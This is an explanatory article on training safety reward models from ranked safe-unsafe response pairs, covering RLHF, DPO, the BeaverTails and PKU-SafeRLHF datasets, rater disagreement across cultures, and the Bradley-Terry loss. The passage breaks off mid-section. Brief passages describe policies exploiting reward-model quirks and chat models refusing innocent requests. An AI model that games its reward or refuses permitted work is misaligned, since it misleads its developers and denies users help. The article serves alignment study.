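# Training reward models on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and what such rankings can carry across cultures

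## Reward models and safety training: the background

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that represents how good or how safe the response is. Developers use that number to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, because the numbers are ultimately based on which responses people preferred when they compared them.

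Reward models are trained on ranked pairs of responses because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a reply is tactful or would help someone hurt a neighbour. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even if they couldn't have written either. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as one of the main intuitions for why preference data works.

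Most later work follows the recipe used to train InstructGPT, a now-obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers have since added other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer. But reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) remains the dominant way to teach preferences, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

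### The three steps

Training starts from a model that already answers questions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired labellers to write sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Many accounts describe this stage, supervised fine-tuning, as the first step of RLHF. The human feedback itself comes afterwards, in three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons. A model writes several responses to one prompt and a rater ranks them. For about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Other developers show two responses and ask how strongly the rater prefers one, on a five- or eight-point scale, though training often uses only which response was preferred. The resulting label is relative, so, as Lambert points out, the preferred response need not be correct and may only be better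 than the alternative. In safety training, raters are asked only which response is safer, and the typical training example is a safe-unsafe pair: two responses to the same prompt, one judged safe and the other unsafe.

Next, the developers fit the reward model to the pairs. They take a language model, often the same fine-tuned model that the policy starts from, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. They then train it with a pairwise ranking loss, which falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. The reward model can be far smaller than the policy. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train policies of up to 175 billion. In a cross-validation experiment, Ouyang and colleagues found that such models correctly predicted about 72% of the preferences of the labellers who had supplied their training data, close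 to the rate of about 73% at which the labellers agreed with each other.

In the third step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. Left unchecked, the process pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Lambert mentions long, confident replies that are no more useful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model's training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, and the policy maximises

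$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* a response, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> the model from which the policy started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the policy and its starting model give every response the same probability, and large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever write. β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

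The penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains. This matters because a reward model's scores are less trustworthy on text unlike its training data.

This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

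where *Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training approaches this policy without reaching it, but the formula shows how much hangs on small differences in score. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. With β at 1, the trained policy favours that response by a little under 3 to 1. With β at 0.1, it does so by about 22,000 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, draw the practical lesson that an error which looks minor in the reward model can become a large one in the policy.

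### Best-of-N selection and direct preference optimisation

A reward model can also be used without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This method is convenient for comparing reward models because the language model stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the scoring. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, selects responses in the same way and then fine-tunes the language model on them.

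Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, takes a different shortcut. One can rearrange the formula for the ideal policy so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore apply the pairwise loss directly to the policy's probabilities, without training a separate reward model or sampling new responses. The policy learns to raise the probability of the preferred response, relative to the starting model, more than that of the rejected one.

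Lambert argues that DPO still learns a reward model implicitly, inside the policy. Limits on what rankings can teach a reward model therefore apply to DPO too. DPO also has a weakness of its own. Because only the margin between the two responses counts, training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one's falls further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability then goes to responses that aren't in the training data, which would be undesirable in safety training. It is still unclear how much this matters in practice.

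### Why developers score safety apart from helpfulness

When someone asks for something dangerous, the most helpful answer is not the least harmful one, and a rater who can give only one ranking has to decide which quality to rank by. Ouyang and colleagues met this problem early but did not solve it. They prioritized helpfulness during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and admitted that these last two were what they really cared about. The finished models followed most instructions, even when doing so could cause real-world harm.

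A year later, in 2023, several chat models failed in the opposite way, refusing innocent requests because of a single alarming word. Asking for the command to "kill" a process on a Linux computer became a standard test. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone, since the instructions developers attached to the deployed models and their guidelines for the training data also contributed. Still, a refusal is nearly always a safe answer, so a single score that weights safety too heavily will reward refusing.

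Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, proposed asking raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal consequences. Raters who judge only helpfulness should prefer the first, and raters who judge only harmlessness should prefer the second. Both rankings are correct, and averaging them would muddle the two criteria. The team, at Peking University, therefore collected two rankings of every pair and used them to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The policy then learns to maximise reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. Training puts more weight on cost when it exceeds the limit, and less when the responses become safer.

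Meta has used a simpler arrangement with fixed weights. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, with a separate set of prompts for each. They then added a third model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would mark a response with a heart. This model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the safety reward model to offset the low scores, which on their own would have taught the policy not to refuse.

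### The people who rate and the people who use

Scoring two criteria separately addresses conflicts between them, but it does not resolve disagreements between raters who are both judging only safety.

The rater pool is the people whose labels train the reward model, and the target population is the people whose judgements the trained model ought to respect. For a public chatbot, the target population may be users in most countries. InstructGPT's rater pool was about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. More than 96% of the data was in English. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so for most pairs there is no way to know whether a second person would have chosen differently.

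Halpern and colleagues describe three ways in which every reward model must generalize: from the responses that raters saw to new responses, from the training prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population. Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of the third. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from about 72% to about 70%, but the fifth group had gone through the same hiring process and screening test and received the same instructions as the other four, so the result is weak evidence about people who differ more from the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people, and that no one can train a system to suit everybody's preferences at once. Han and colleagues say that the assumption that annotators represent real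 users fails when a system is deployed at massive scale.

### Two examples

Two invented examples illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a parent writes, "My son is 16. We are having a family dinner on Saturday. Is it all right for him to have some wine with us?" There are three candidate responses.

- (a) "Yes, that's fine. Pour him a small glass, serve it with the food, keep water on the table and leave it at one."
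- (b) "The law on this varies from place to place, and so does custom. Check what the law allows where you live. If it permits wine at home and you are comfortable with it, keep to a small glass with food. If not, offer him something without alcohol."
- (c) "I can't help with giving alcohol to a 16-year-old."

Two raters asked to order these responses by safety alone can disagree without either misreading the question or making a slip. A rater from a community where teenagers commonly taste wine at the family table may find nothing harmful in (a). She may even rank it above (c), because a refusal leaves the parent without advice on how much is sensible. Another rater, who believes that any alcohol is harmful for a minor or that alcohol is forbidden to everyone, will put (c) first and (a) last, and may dislike (b) for treating the matter as open.

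In the second example, a user writes that he wants to kill as many people as possible at a street festival and asks for a plan. One response supplies the plan, and the other refuses and urges him to contact a crisis line. Much as in the serial-killer case, the two criteria give different rankings, because the plan does what the user asked. But raters in all the communities rank the refusal first on safety.

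The choice of rater community matters a great deal for the wine request but hardly at all for the festival request. Given the same prompt about wine and the same two responses, one pool of raters will label (a) safer than (c), and another will label (c) safer than (a). A standard reward model has to return one number for each response, and its input is only the prompt and the response, with no record of who made the judgement or who will read the answer. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual method treats conflicting labels as noise around a common truth. They argue that where the disagreement is real, fitting the model amounts to merging many people's judgements into one by a rule that the developer may never have chosen.

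## What a safe-unsafe dataset contains and who labels it

A rater pool influences a reward model only through the records in the model's training data. Three related projects at Peking University have published safety rankings and described in detail how they collected them. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic procedure, which Dai and colleagues followed when they collected the separate rankings for Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) then added more categories of harm, a severity scale and assistance from GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

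### One record, field by field

The PKU-SafeRLHF paper includes a complete record. The prompt comes from a user whose company faces a government lawsuit, and who asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The rest of the record looks like this, with the responses shortened:

| Field | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Recommends paying through an intermediary and disguising where the money came from | Warns that bribery is illegal and suggests seeing an attorney |
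| Safety label | Unsafe | Safe |
| Harm categories | Privacy violation, economic crime, white-collar crime | None |
| Severity | Moderate | None |
| Harmlessness ranking | Lower | Higher |
| Helpfulness ranking | Lower | Higher |

The two rankings compare responses, while everything above them in the table describes a single response. A safety label covers the prompt and the response together, so a dangerous question can be labeled "safe" if the answer removes the danger, and an innocent-looking answer can be unsafe because of what it agrees with. In one example from the BeaverTails instructions, a user makes an antisemitic claim and the model replies "I agree!" The reply contains no slur or threat, but raters should mark it unsafe because it does not rebut the claim.

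BeaverTails uses 14 harm categories, from violence, self-harm and child abuse to "controversial topics, politics". A rater can assign several to the same response. PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 categories, without the one for controversial topics but with others added, including "endangering national security" and "disrupting public order". The categories overlap a good deal. For example, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55.

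Severity has three levels. Minor harm is slight, breaks no law and needs no outside help. Moderate harm may break the law and requires a government or professional body to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, rates 13.5% of the unsafe responses as minor, 72.5% as moderate and 14% as severe. Since the scale refers to the law, the same response can belong at different levels in different countries. The guidelines give possession of a little marijuana for personal use as an example of minor harm, although it is a crime in many countries.

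In the bribery record, the raters found response B more helpful, which is a little surprising because the user asked how to pay a bribe and only response A explains how. Perhaps they thought legal advice would serve the user better. Raters may also find it hard to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, even when instructed to. The record has no field for who made the judgements or where they live.

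### What each kind of pair teaches

The bribery record is a safe-unsafe pair. Such pairs train a reward model to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, at least for the prompts in the data. But raters label each response independently, so many pairs contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones.

When both responses are safe, BeaverTails raters are instructed to favor the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. A flat refusal counts as safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts or moral guidance counts as safer. A reward model trained on these pairs should therefore learn to score a refusal with an explanation higher than a bare one.

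Pairs in which both responses are unsafe teach a reward model degrees of harm. In another PKU-SafeRLHF record, a user asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend deceptive emails, and both are labeled "unsafe" and "severe". The raters still judged one less harmful and the other more helpful. Such rankings are useful in training because a policy that often gives dangerous answers can improve by giving less dangerous ones. However, the higher-ranked response may still be one that no developer would want a user to see.

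The BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF papers do not report how many pairs have one safe and one unsafe response, two safe responses or two unsafe ones, and Dai and colleagues give these counts only in a chart. A rough estimate is possible for BeaverTails, where 44.6% of the safety labels are "safe". If responses were paired at random, about 49% of pairs would be mixed, 20% would be all safe and 31% all unsafe. Real pairs share a prompt, and some prompts lead to unsafe answers much more often than others, so the true share of mixed pairs is probably below half.

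The mix also shifts as the policy improves. Dai and colleagues collected new responses from their latest policy in each of three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53% before training to about 2% after the third round. A policy that rarely gives an unsafe answer supplies few safe-unsafe pairs, so from the second round on, the researchers red-teamed the policy, attacking it themselves to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

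### How raters move from safety labels to rankings

Most of the provocative questions in BeaverTails come from an earlier Anthropic red-teaming dataset, and some come from a Chinese safety dataset. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small open model that is long obsolete, write several answers to each question. Raters then worked in two stages.

In the first stage, a rater checks one question and its answer against each of the 14 categories. The answer is labeled safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. In the second stage, a rater sees several responses to one prompt, each with its safety label, and ranks them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must rank above every unsafe one, and any other order counts as a logical error under the instructions. A rater who thinks a safety label is wrong can flag the response and rank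 it by the label they think is correct. The research team later checks the flagged cases and corrects them where necessary.

Apart from these rare flagged cases, the two safety labels in a safe-unsafe pair already determine its harmlessness ranking, so rankings add information only when both responses have the same label.

The team adopted this procedure after a simpler one failed. For the first two weeks, raters judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step. They and the researchers disagreed so often about what counted as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. They had particular trouble agreeing on how correct a response has to be to count as harmless, and on how an assistant should handle subjects such as marijuana legalisation and gun control. Splitting the task into yes-or-no questions about specific harms raised agreement by about 15%.

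The larger release of BeaverTails has 16,851 prompts and 361,903 ranked pairs. Its headline figure of 333,963 labelled responses includes repeated labels for 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, each labelled by an average of 3.34 raters. Raters can therefore be compared with each other, which isn't possible in the smaller first release because only one person labelled each response. Dai and colleagues also measured agreement for Safe RLHF, and compared their separate rankings with a single overall ranking of the same kind of data.

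| What raters judged | Agreement in BeaverTails | Agreement in Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one response is safe | 81.7% | Not reported |
| Which response is less harmful | 60.9% | 66.5% |
| Which response is more helpful | 62.4% | 69.0% |
| Which response is better overall | Not reported | 61.7% |

Raters agreed on harmlessness 61% of the time, which is not much better than the roughly 50% expected if two people chose at random. They agreed much more often on safety labels for the same responses. The ordering rule helps to explain the difference. Raters who agree on which response in a pair is safe and which is unsafe must rank the pair the same way, so disagreement about rankings must come from differing safety labels or from pairs in which both responses are safe or both unsafe. When both responses have the same label, raters are often choosing between two refusals or two versions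 of the same bad advice.

Dai and colleagues present higher agreement among their raters as an advantage of ranking harmlessness and helpfulness separately. That advantage looks less certain because the BeaverTails raters also ranked the two qualities separately, yet agreed on harmlessness slightly less often than the Safe RLHF raters agreed on a single overall ranking. Dai and colleagues' quality checks are better evidence for separate rankings, since researchers approved at least 90% of the separate rankings they inspected but less than 80% of the single ones.

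### GPT-4 as an assistant rater

PKU-SafeRLHF has more prompts but fewer rankings, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled responses and 166,800 ranked pairs. Of the responses, 54% are safe and 46% are unsafe. Language models wrote nearly 78% of the prompts. For each harm category, the researchers gave a model guidelines and examples and asked for questions of increasing severity. Versions of Alpaca then wrote the responses. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers generated ten candidates for the second response in each pair and chose among those least similar to the first.

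GPT-4 evaluated each question and answer, recommended labels and wrote an analysis, which the human raters read before making their own judgement. GPT-4 also did the first quality inspection. It checked 20% of the labelled data and sent a batch back if fewer than 80% of the labels passed. A human team and then the researchers inspected further samples.

Ji and colleagues report that this arrangement greatly improved consistency, but their figures do not show how often two ordinary raters agreed. Raters agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3% of judgements and with the researchers on 83.8%, while GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 86.2%. None of these figures measures independent agreement, because the raters had seen GPT-4's recommendation. If GPT-4 shares a blind spot with the researchers, or favours one community's standards, the procedure will tend to spread that bias through the labels while making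 them look more reliable.

### HH-RLHF and the single choice

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022, is an older and simpler dataset. Each record contains a conversation, often with several turns, and one choice between two responses. Some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness, but no pair is ranked separately on both. The records also have no safety label, harm category or severity level. Choosing a refusal over a response that gives dangerous instructions reflects an important difference, but it is recorded in the same way as a choice between two responses that both give such instructions.

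For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers from policies trained on different data with those of the original Alpaca-7B. The policy trained on HH-RLHF won 66% of comparisons on harmlessness and 65% on helpfulness. The policy trained on BeaverTails, which ranks the two qualities separately, won 83% and 86%. The researchers also noticed that policies trained on HH-RLHF often declined to answer or gave too little detail.

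The comparison favours BeaverTails but does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the policy with separate rankings also used a different training algorithm, one that adjusts the weight on safety during training. Raters also gave the team's own responses a single ranking that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third policy trained on these rankings had win rates of 69% on harmlessness and 65% on helpfulness. That is close to the result for HH-RLHF, so the origin of the data may matter less than the number of rankings or the choice of algorithm. The PKU-SafeRLHF experiments have the same limitation, because the algorithm changed each time the rankings did. Moving from single to separate rankings raised the harmlessness win rate from 88.6% to 94.0% for one version of Alpaca and only from 86.1% to 86.5% for another.

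### The raters and their instructions

About 70 people labelled BeaverTails. A company called AIJet Data recruited them, and they worked full time for an estimated 7 to 9 US dollars an hour. All had at least a college education and had passed the College English Test, a Chinese national examination. The paper does not state their nationality or give a breakdown by age, sex, religion or region, but it compares their pay with the minimum wage in Beijing. This comparison and the examination suggest that most or all of them were in China.

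Dai and colleagues describe what appears to be the same team, with 70 raters chosen from about 200 candidates and employed at the same rates by a local company. The researchers considered recruiting through the international platforms Amazon MTurk and Upwork, but preferred a local partner because they could meet face to face and control the work more closely. The PKU-SafeRLHF paper describes 28 full-time workers with experience of labelling text for commercial language models, and again uses Beijing's minimum wage for comparison, but does not report the workers' nationality, native language or education.

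In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their raters' similar cultural backgrounds could narrow the range of human preferences represented, and say they planned to recruit more widely. Some newer datasets, such as Community Alignment, include ratings from people in several countries.

To join the BeaverTails team, candidates also had to give the same answers as the researchers on at least 90% of a test. Researchers then inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, with many meetings and the new two-stage procedure, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. These checks make sense if the aim is to apply a written standard consistently. But people who persistently saw safety differently from the researchers either failed the test or learned to label as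 the researchers did, so high agreement among the raters is poor evidence that people in general would agree.

The standard contains judgements that other communities might not share. The violence and incitement category in the BeaverTails instructions includes encouraging users to join demonstrations, alongside arson and street shootings. The instructions list eating dog meat as a controversial topic, and strong opinions on such topics are unsafe, while neutral accounts of both sides are safe. They also require a model to refuse to give private information about someone, even to that person's relatives.

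PKU-SafeRLHF goes further on politics. It lists "discussing private reactionary topics" among minor harms to national security, and organised, unauthorised protests of medium size among moderate harms to public order. In a worked example, a user disappointed with society asks how to protest against the government. One response describes a secret organisation that prepares for armed struggle. The other proposes mass demonstrations, promoted through fake accounts and misleading posts. The guidelines rate the second response as safer but still moderately harmful. Raters in many places would probably accept that ranking and might also object to the fake accounts, but they would be less likely to agree that an unauthorised protest is harmful in itself.

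The instructions can settle a cultural disagreement before any rater sees it. In the example of the parent who asked whether a 16-year-old may drink some wine at a family dinner, raters might regard all three responses as safe. The instructions would then favour response (b), which explains that law and custom vary, because they prefer neutral answers with low legal risk. They also prefer advice to bare refusal, which puts (c) at a disadvantage. A rater who believes that no child should drink alcohol would have to mark (a) and (b) as unsafe to get a different result, and might then fail the quality check. The label would look like an ordinary human preference but would reflect the instructions more than the rater's own view.

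### Pairs made without human rankings

Human labelling is slow and expensive, particularly in languages with few trained raters. A cheaper method is to create one response that is safe by design and another known to be unsafe, then assume that the first ranks higher. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to test how well reward models and other automatic evaluators work across languages. An evaluator passes an item if it gives the preferred response the higher score. The safety portion has 914 pairs in ten languages.

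The researchers took dangerous prompts and unsafe responses from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and translated both with Google Translate. To produce the safe responses, they instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to refuse each request and explain why. An automatic filter then checked that the refusals were harmless. No person had to compare the two responses, because each pair was built with the refusal as the preferred response.

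The safe responses were newly written by a capable language model, while the unsafe ones were machine translations. In their quality checks, Son and colleagues found that the safe responses were more fluent as well as less harmful. They argue that the difference in fluency does not invalidate the pairs, since the preferred response is better on both counts.

That defence is sound about which response should rank higher. But a pass is hard to interpret, because an evaluator that cannot recognise harm could still succeed by choosing the more natural prose, or by learning that refusals always win, since every safe response is a refusal. If developers trained a reward model on pairs built this way, the pairwise loss would reward these shortcuts as readily as it would reward recognising harm.

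Low scores on the safety pairs are easier to interpret than high ones. Several of the evaluators that Son and colleagues tested in 2024 did far worse than chance. One reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, chose the safe response only 14% of the time. A preference for fluent text cannot explain this, because the unsafe responses were less fluent. Fluency might have contributed to the 82% scored by the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, but the score alone does not show how much.

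Drawing both responses from the same model reduces the problem. For their mathematics questions, Son and colleagues had one model attempt each question 32 times, then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. In BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B wrote both the safe and the unsafe answers, so neither kind came from a better writer. Even then, the responses can differ in ways unrelated to harm. The BeaverTails instructions, for instance, favour safe answers with more advice and facts. These will often be longer, so a reward model may learn to prefer length.

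## The pairwise ranking loss and what it can learn

A ranking label records which of two responses a rater judged safer, but not by how much. To turn these labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most take it from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long used to rank players or teams from match results.

### From match results to a loss

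The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor *i* a positive strength *s<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

A competitor three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three matches in four. In a reward model, the competitors are two responses to one prompt. A network's output can be negative while a strength cannot, so the strength of a response is defined as *e* raised to the power of its score. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the safe response's strength, as Lambert does in his derivation, only the difference between the scores remains:

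$$P(y_s \succ y_u\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_s)}}{e^{r(x,y_s)}+e^{r(x,y_u)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_s)-r(x,y_u)$$

Here *y<sub>s</sub>* is the safe response, *y<sub>u</sub>* the unsafe one and Δ the score gap. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, a large positive gap gives nearly one, and a large negative gap gives nearly zero.

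Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' labels as probable as possible. The probability of all the labels together is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, each pair contributes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\Delta)=\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

The pairwise ranking loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each label. Maximising the average probability itself would be a different objective, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If the model's probability for a label falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss on that pair rises by 2.3, but the average probability hardly changes.

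Safety rankings usually contain far fewer comparisons per item than sports results do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million votes, an average of more than 26,000 matches per chatbot. A response in a preference dataset is often compared only once, which is far too little to estimate a separate strength for it. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. It can do this because it computes every score from the text with the same parameters, so a label on one answer about bribery also changes the scores of similar answers.

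### How the network produces a score

The language model processes the prompt and the response as one text. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. A small linear layer, the scalar head, multiplies each number in that hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

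The network scores each response separately, and only the loss compares the two scores, so a trained reward model can score a single response even though it learned entirely from comparisons. Developers usually go through the data only once. When Ouyang and colleagues made several passes, the reward model quickly overfitted, becoming better at ranking its training pairs but worse at ranking new ones.

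If raters have ranked more than two responses, the developers can split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of A over B over C over D gives six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, so the model did not learn from pairs that a rater considered equally good. They also kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single parameter update, so that the model would not train on the same responses repeatedly in different batches. They averaged the losses of these pairs so that a prompt with nine ranked responses would not count for more than one with four.

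A related formula, the Plackett-Luce model, handles a ranking without splitting it into pairs. It treats ranking as choosing the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. With only two responses, it is identical to Bradley-Terry.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model gives the safe answer to the bribery question a score of 1.2 and the unsafe answer a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model's probability that a rater picks the safe answer is σ(1) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313.

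The gradient gives the strength and direction of the correction. Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta}=-\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

The minus sign means that widening the gap lowers the loss. The size of the gradient, here 0.269, is the probability the model gave to the rater preferring the response they rejected. The gradient is the same size for both scores, so training pushes the safe score up and the unsafe one down equally.

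If the scores had been the other way round, the gap would be −1, the loss 1.313 and the gradient 0.731 in size.

| Score gap (safe minus unsafe) | Probability that the safe response wins | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

So most of the correction comes from pairs that the model orders wrongly or barely gets right. This is true even when the label is wrong. At a score gap of 5, one reversed label pulls the scores together about as strongly as 148 correct labels push them apart.

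### Adding a constant changes nothing

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the same loss as 101.2 and 100.2, or −3.8 and −4.8. A developer could add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing the training loss.

So if the answer to the bribery question scores 1.2 and the answer to the wine question scores 0.9, we can't conclude that the bribery answer is safer, or that either answer is safe enough to send. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists the lack of a trustworthy acceptance threshold among the main weaknesses of Bradley-Terry reward models. In practice the constants don't vary freely, because one network computes all the scores, but nothing in the loss sets them to a meaningful level. Developers who need a cut-off have to get it another way, such as by adding a classification term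 to the loss.

For many uses, the missing constant does not matter. Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. It also cancels in the formula for the ideal policy, where *Z(x)* absorbs it.

One way to tie the levels together is to ask raters to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this and found that it produced better reward models than comparisons within one prompt, particularly when the answers to a prompt were similar. However, they simulated the raters with an existing reward model, which could score any two texts on one scale. A person might find it much harder to decide whether a careless answer about wine is safer than a vague one about bribery.

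### Pairs that always get the same label

If every label on a pair favours the same response, no finite gap between the scores minimises the loss. At a gap of 5, or even 50, the gradient is small but still points towards a wider gap. The gap stops growing when the developers end training, when penalties on large parameters limit the scores, or when the same parameters also have to fit other pairs.

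When raters always prefer the same response in a pair, the loss pushes the gap between the two rewards wider without limit. Safe-unsafe pairs are especially prone to this, because under the BeaverTails instructions the safety labels already determine their ranking. The gap then depends on how easily the network can separate the two texts and how long it trains, and only indirectly on how bad the unsafe response is. For example, if a plan for mass murder and a mild insult are each paired with a harmless reply that raters always prefer, the loss doesn't require the gap to be larger for the plan than for the insult.

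The effect is harder to contain in DPO, which applies the same loss to the policy's own probabilities. The gap equals β times a difference of log-probabilities, so for it to grow without limit, the rejected response's probability must fall towards zero relative to the preferred one's, whatever the value of β. The penalty for leaving the starting model then no longer restrains the policy effectively. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant designed to prevent this. IPO penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target of 1, so training shrinks the gap once it exceeds 1.

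### Split labels and the log-odds

Now suppose that a share *p* of the labels on a pair favours one response and the rest favour the other. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and its derivative is σ(Δ) − *p*, the predicted share minus the actual one. It reaches zero when the two are equal, which happens at

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This quantity is the log-odds. At 60 per cent agreement the best gap is log 1.5, or 0.405.

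| Share of labels favouring one response | Best score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.405 |
| 75% | 1.099 |
| 90% | 2.197 |
| 99% | 4.595 |
| 100% | No finite value |

The size of a gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, at least in an ideal case where the model can set each gap freely. A gap of 0.405 results if 40 per cent of raters misread a response that is plainly less safe, and also if 40 per cent belong to a community with a different view of teenagers and wine. In the second case, training on the votes aggregates conflicting judgements.

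IPO's squared loss puts the same votes on a different scale. The gap that minimises it is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of votes for the preferred response, so a 60 per cent majority gives 0.2 and a unanimous vote gives 1. The choice of loss therefore also determines how much more weight a unanimous judgement gets than a narrow majority.

Few datasets contain enough labels per pair to show a 60 to 40 split among annotators, and a pair with a single label looks unanimous. The reward model can learn a moderate gap between two scores only because similar pairs elsewhere in the data have opposite labels. The network gives similar texts similar scores, so it averages over their labels. A network trained long enough to memorise each pair would lose this averaging, which is one reason to stop after a single pass through the data.

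### Margins

The standard loss discards any information about how strongly raters prefer a response. In the paper on its Llama 2 models, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tried to use it. Raters chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure", and the developers subtracted a margin *m* from the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

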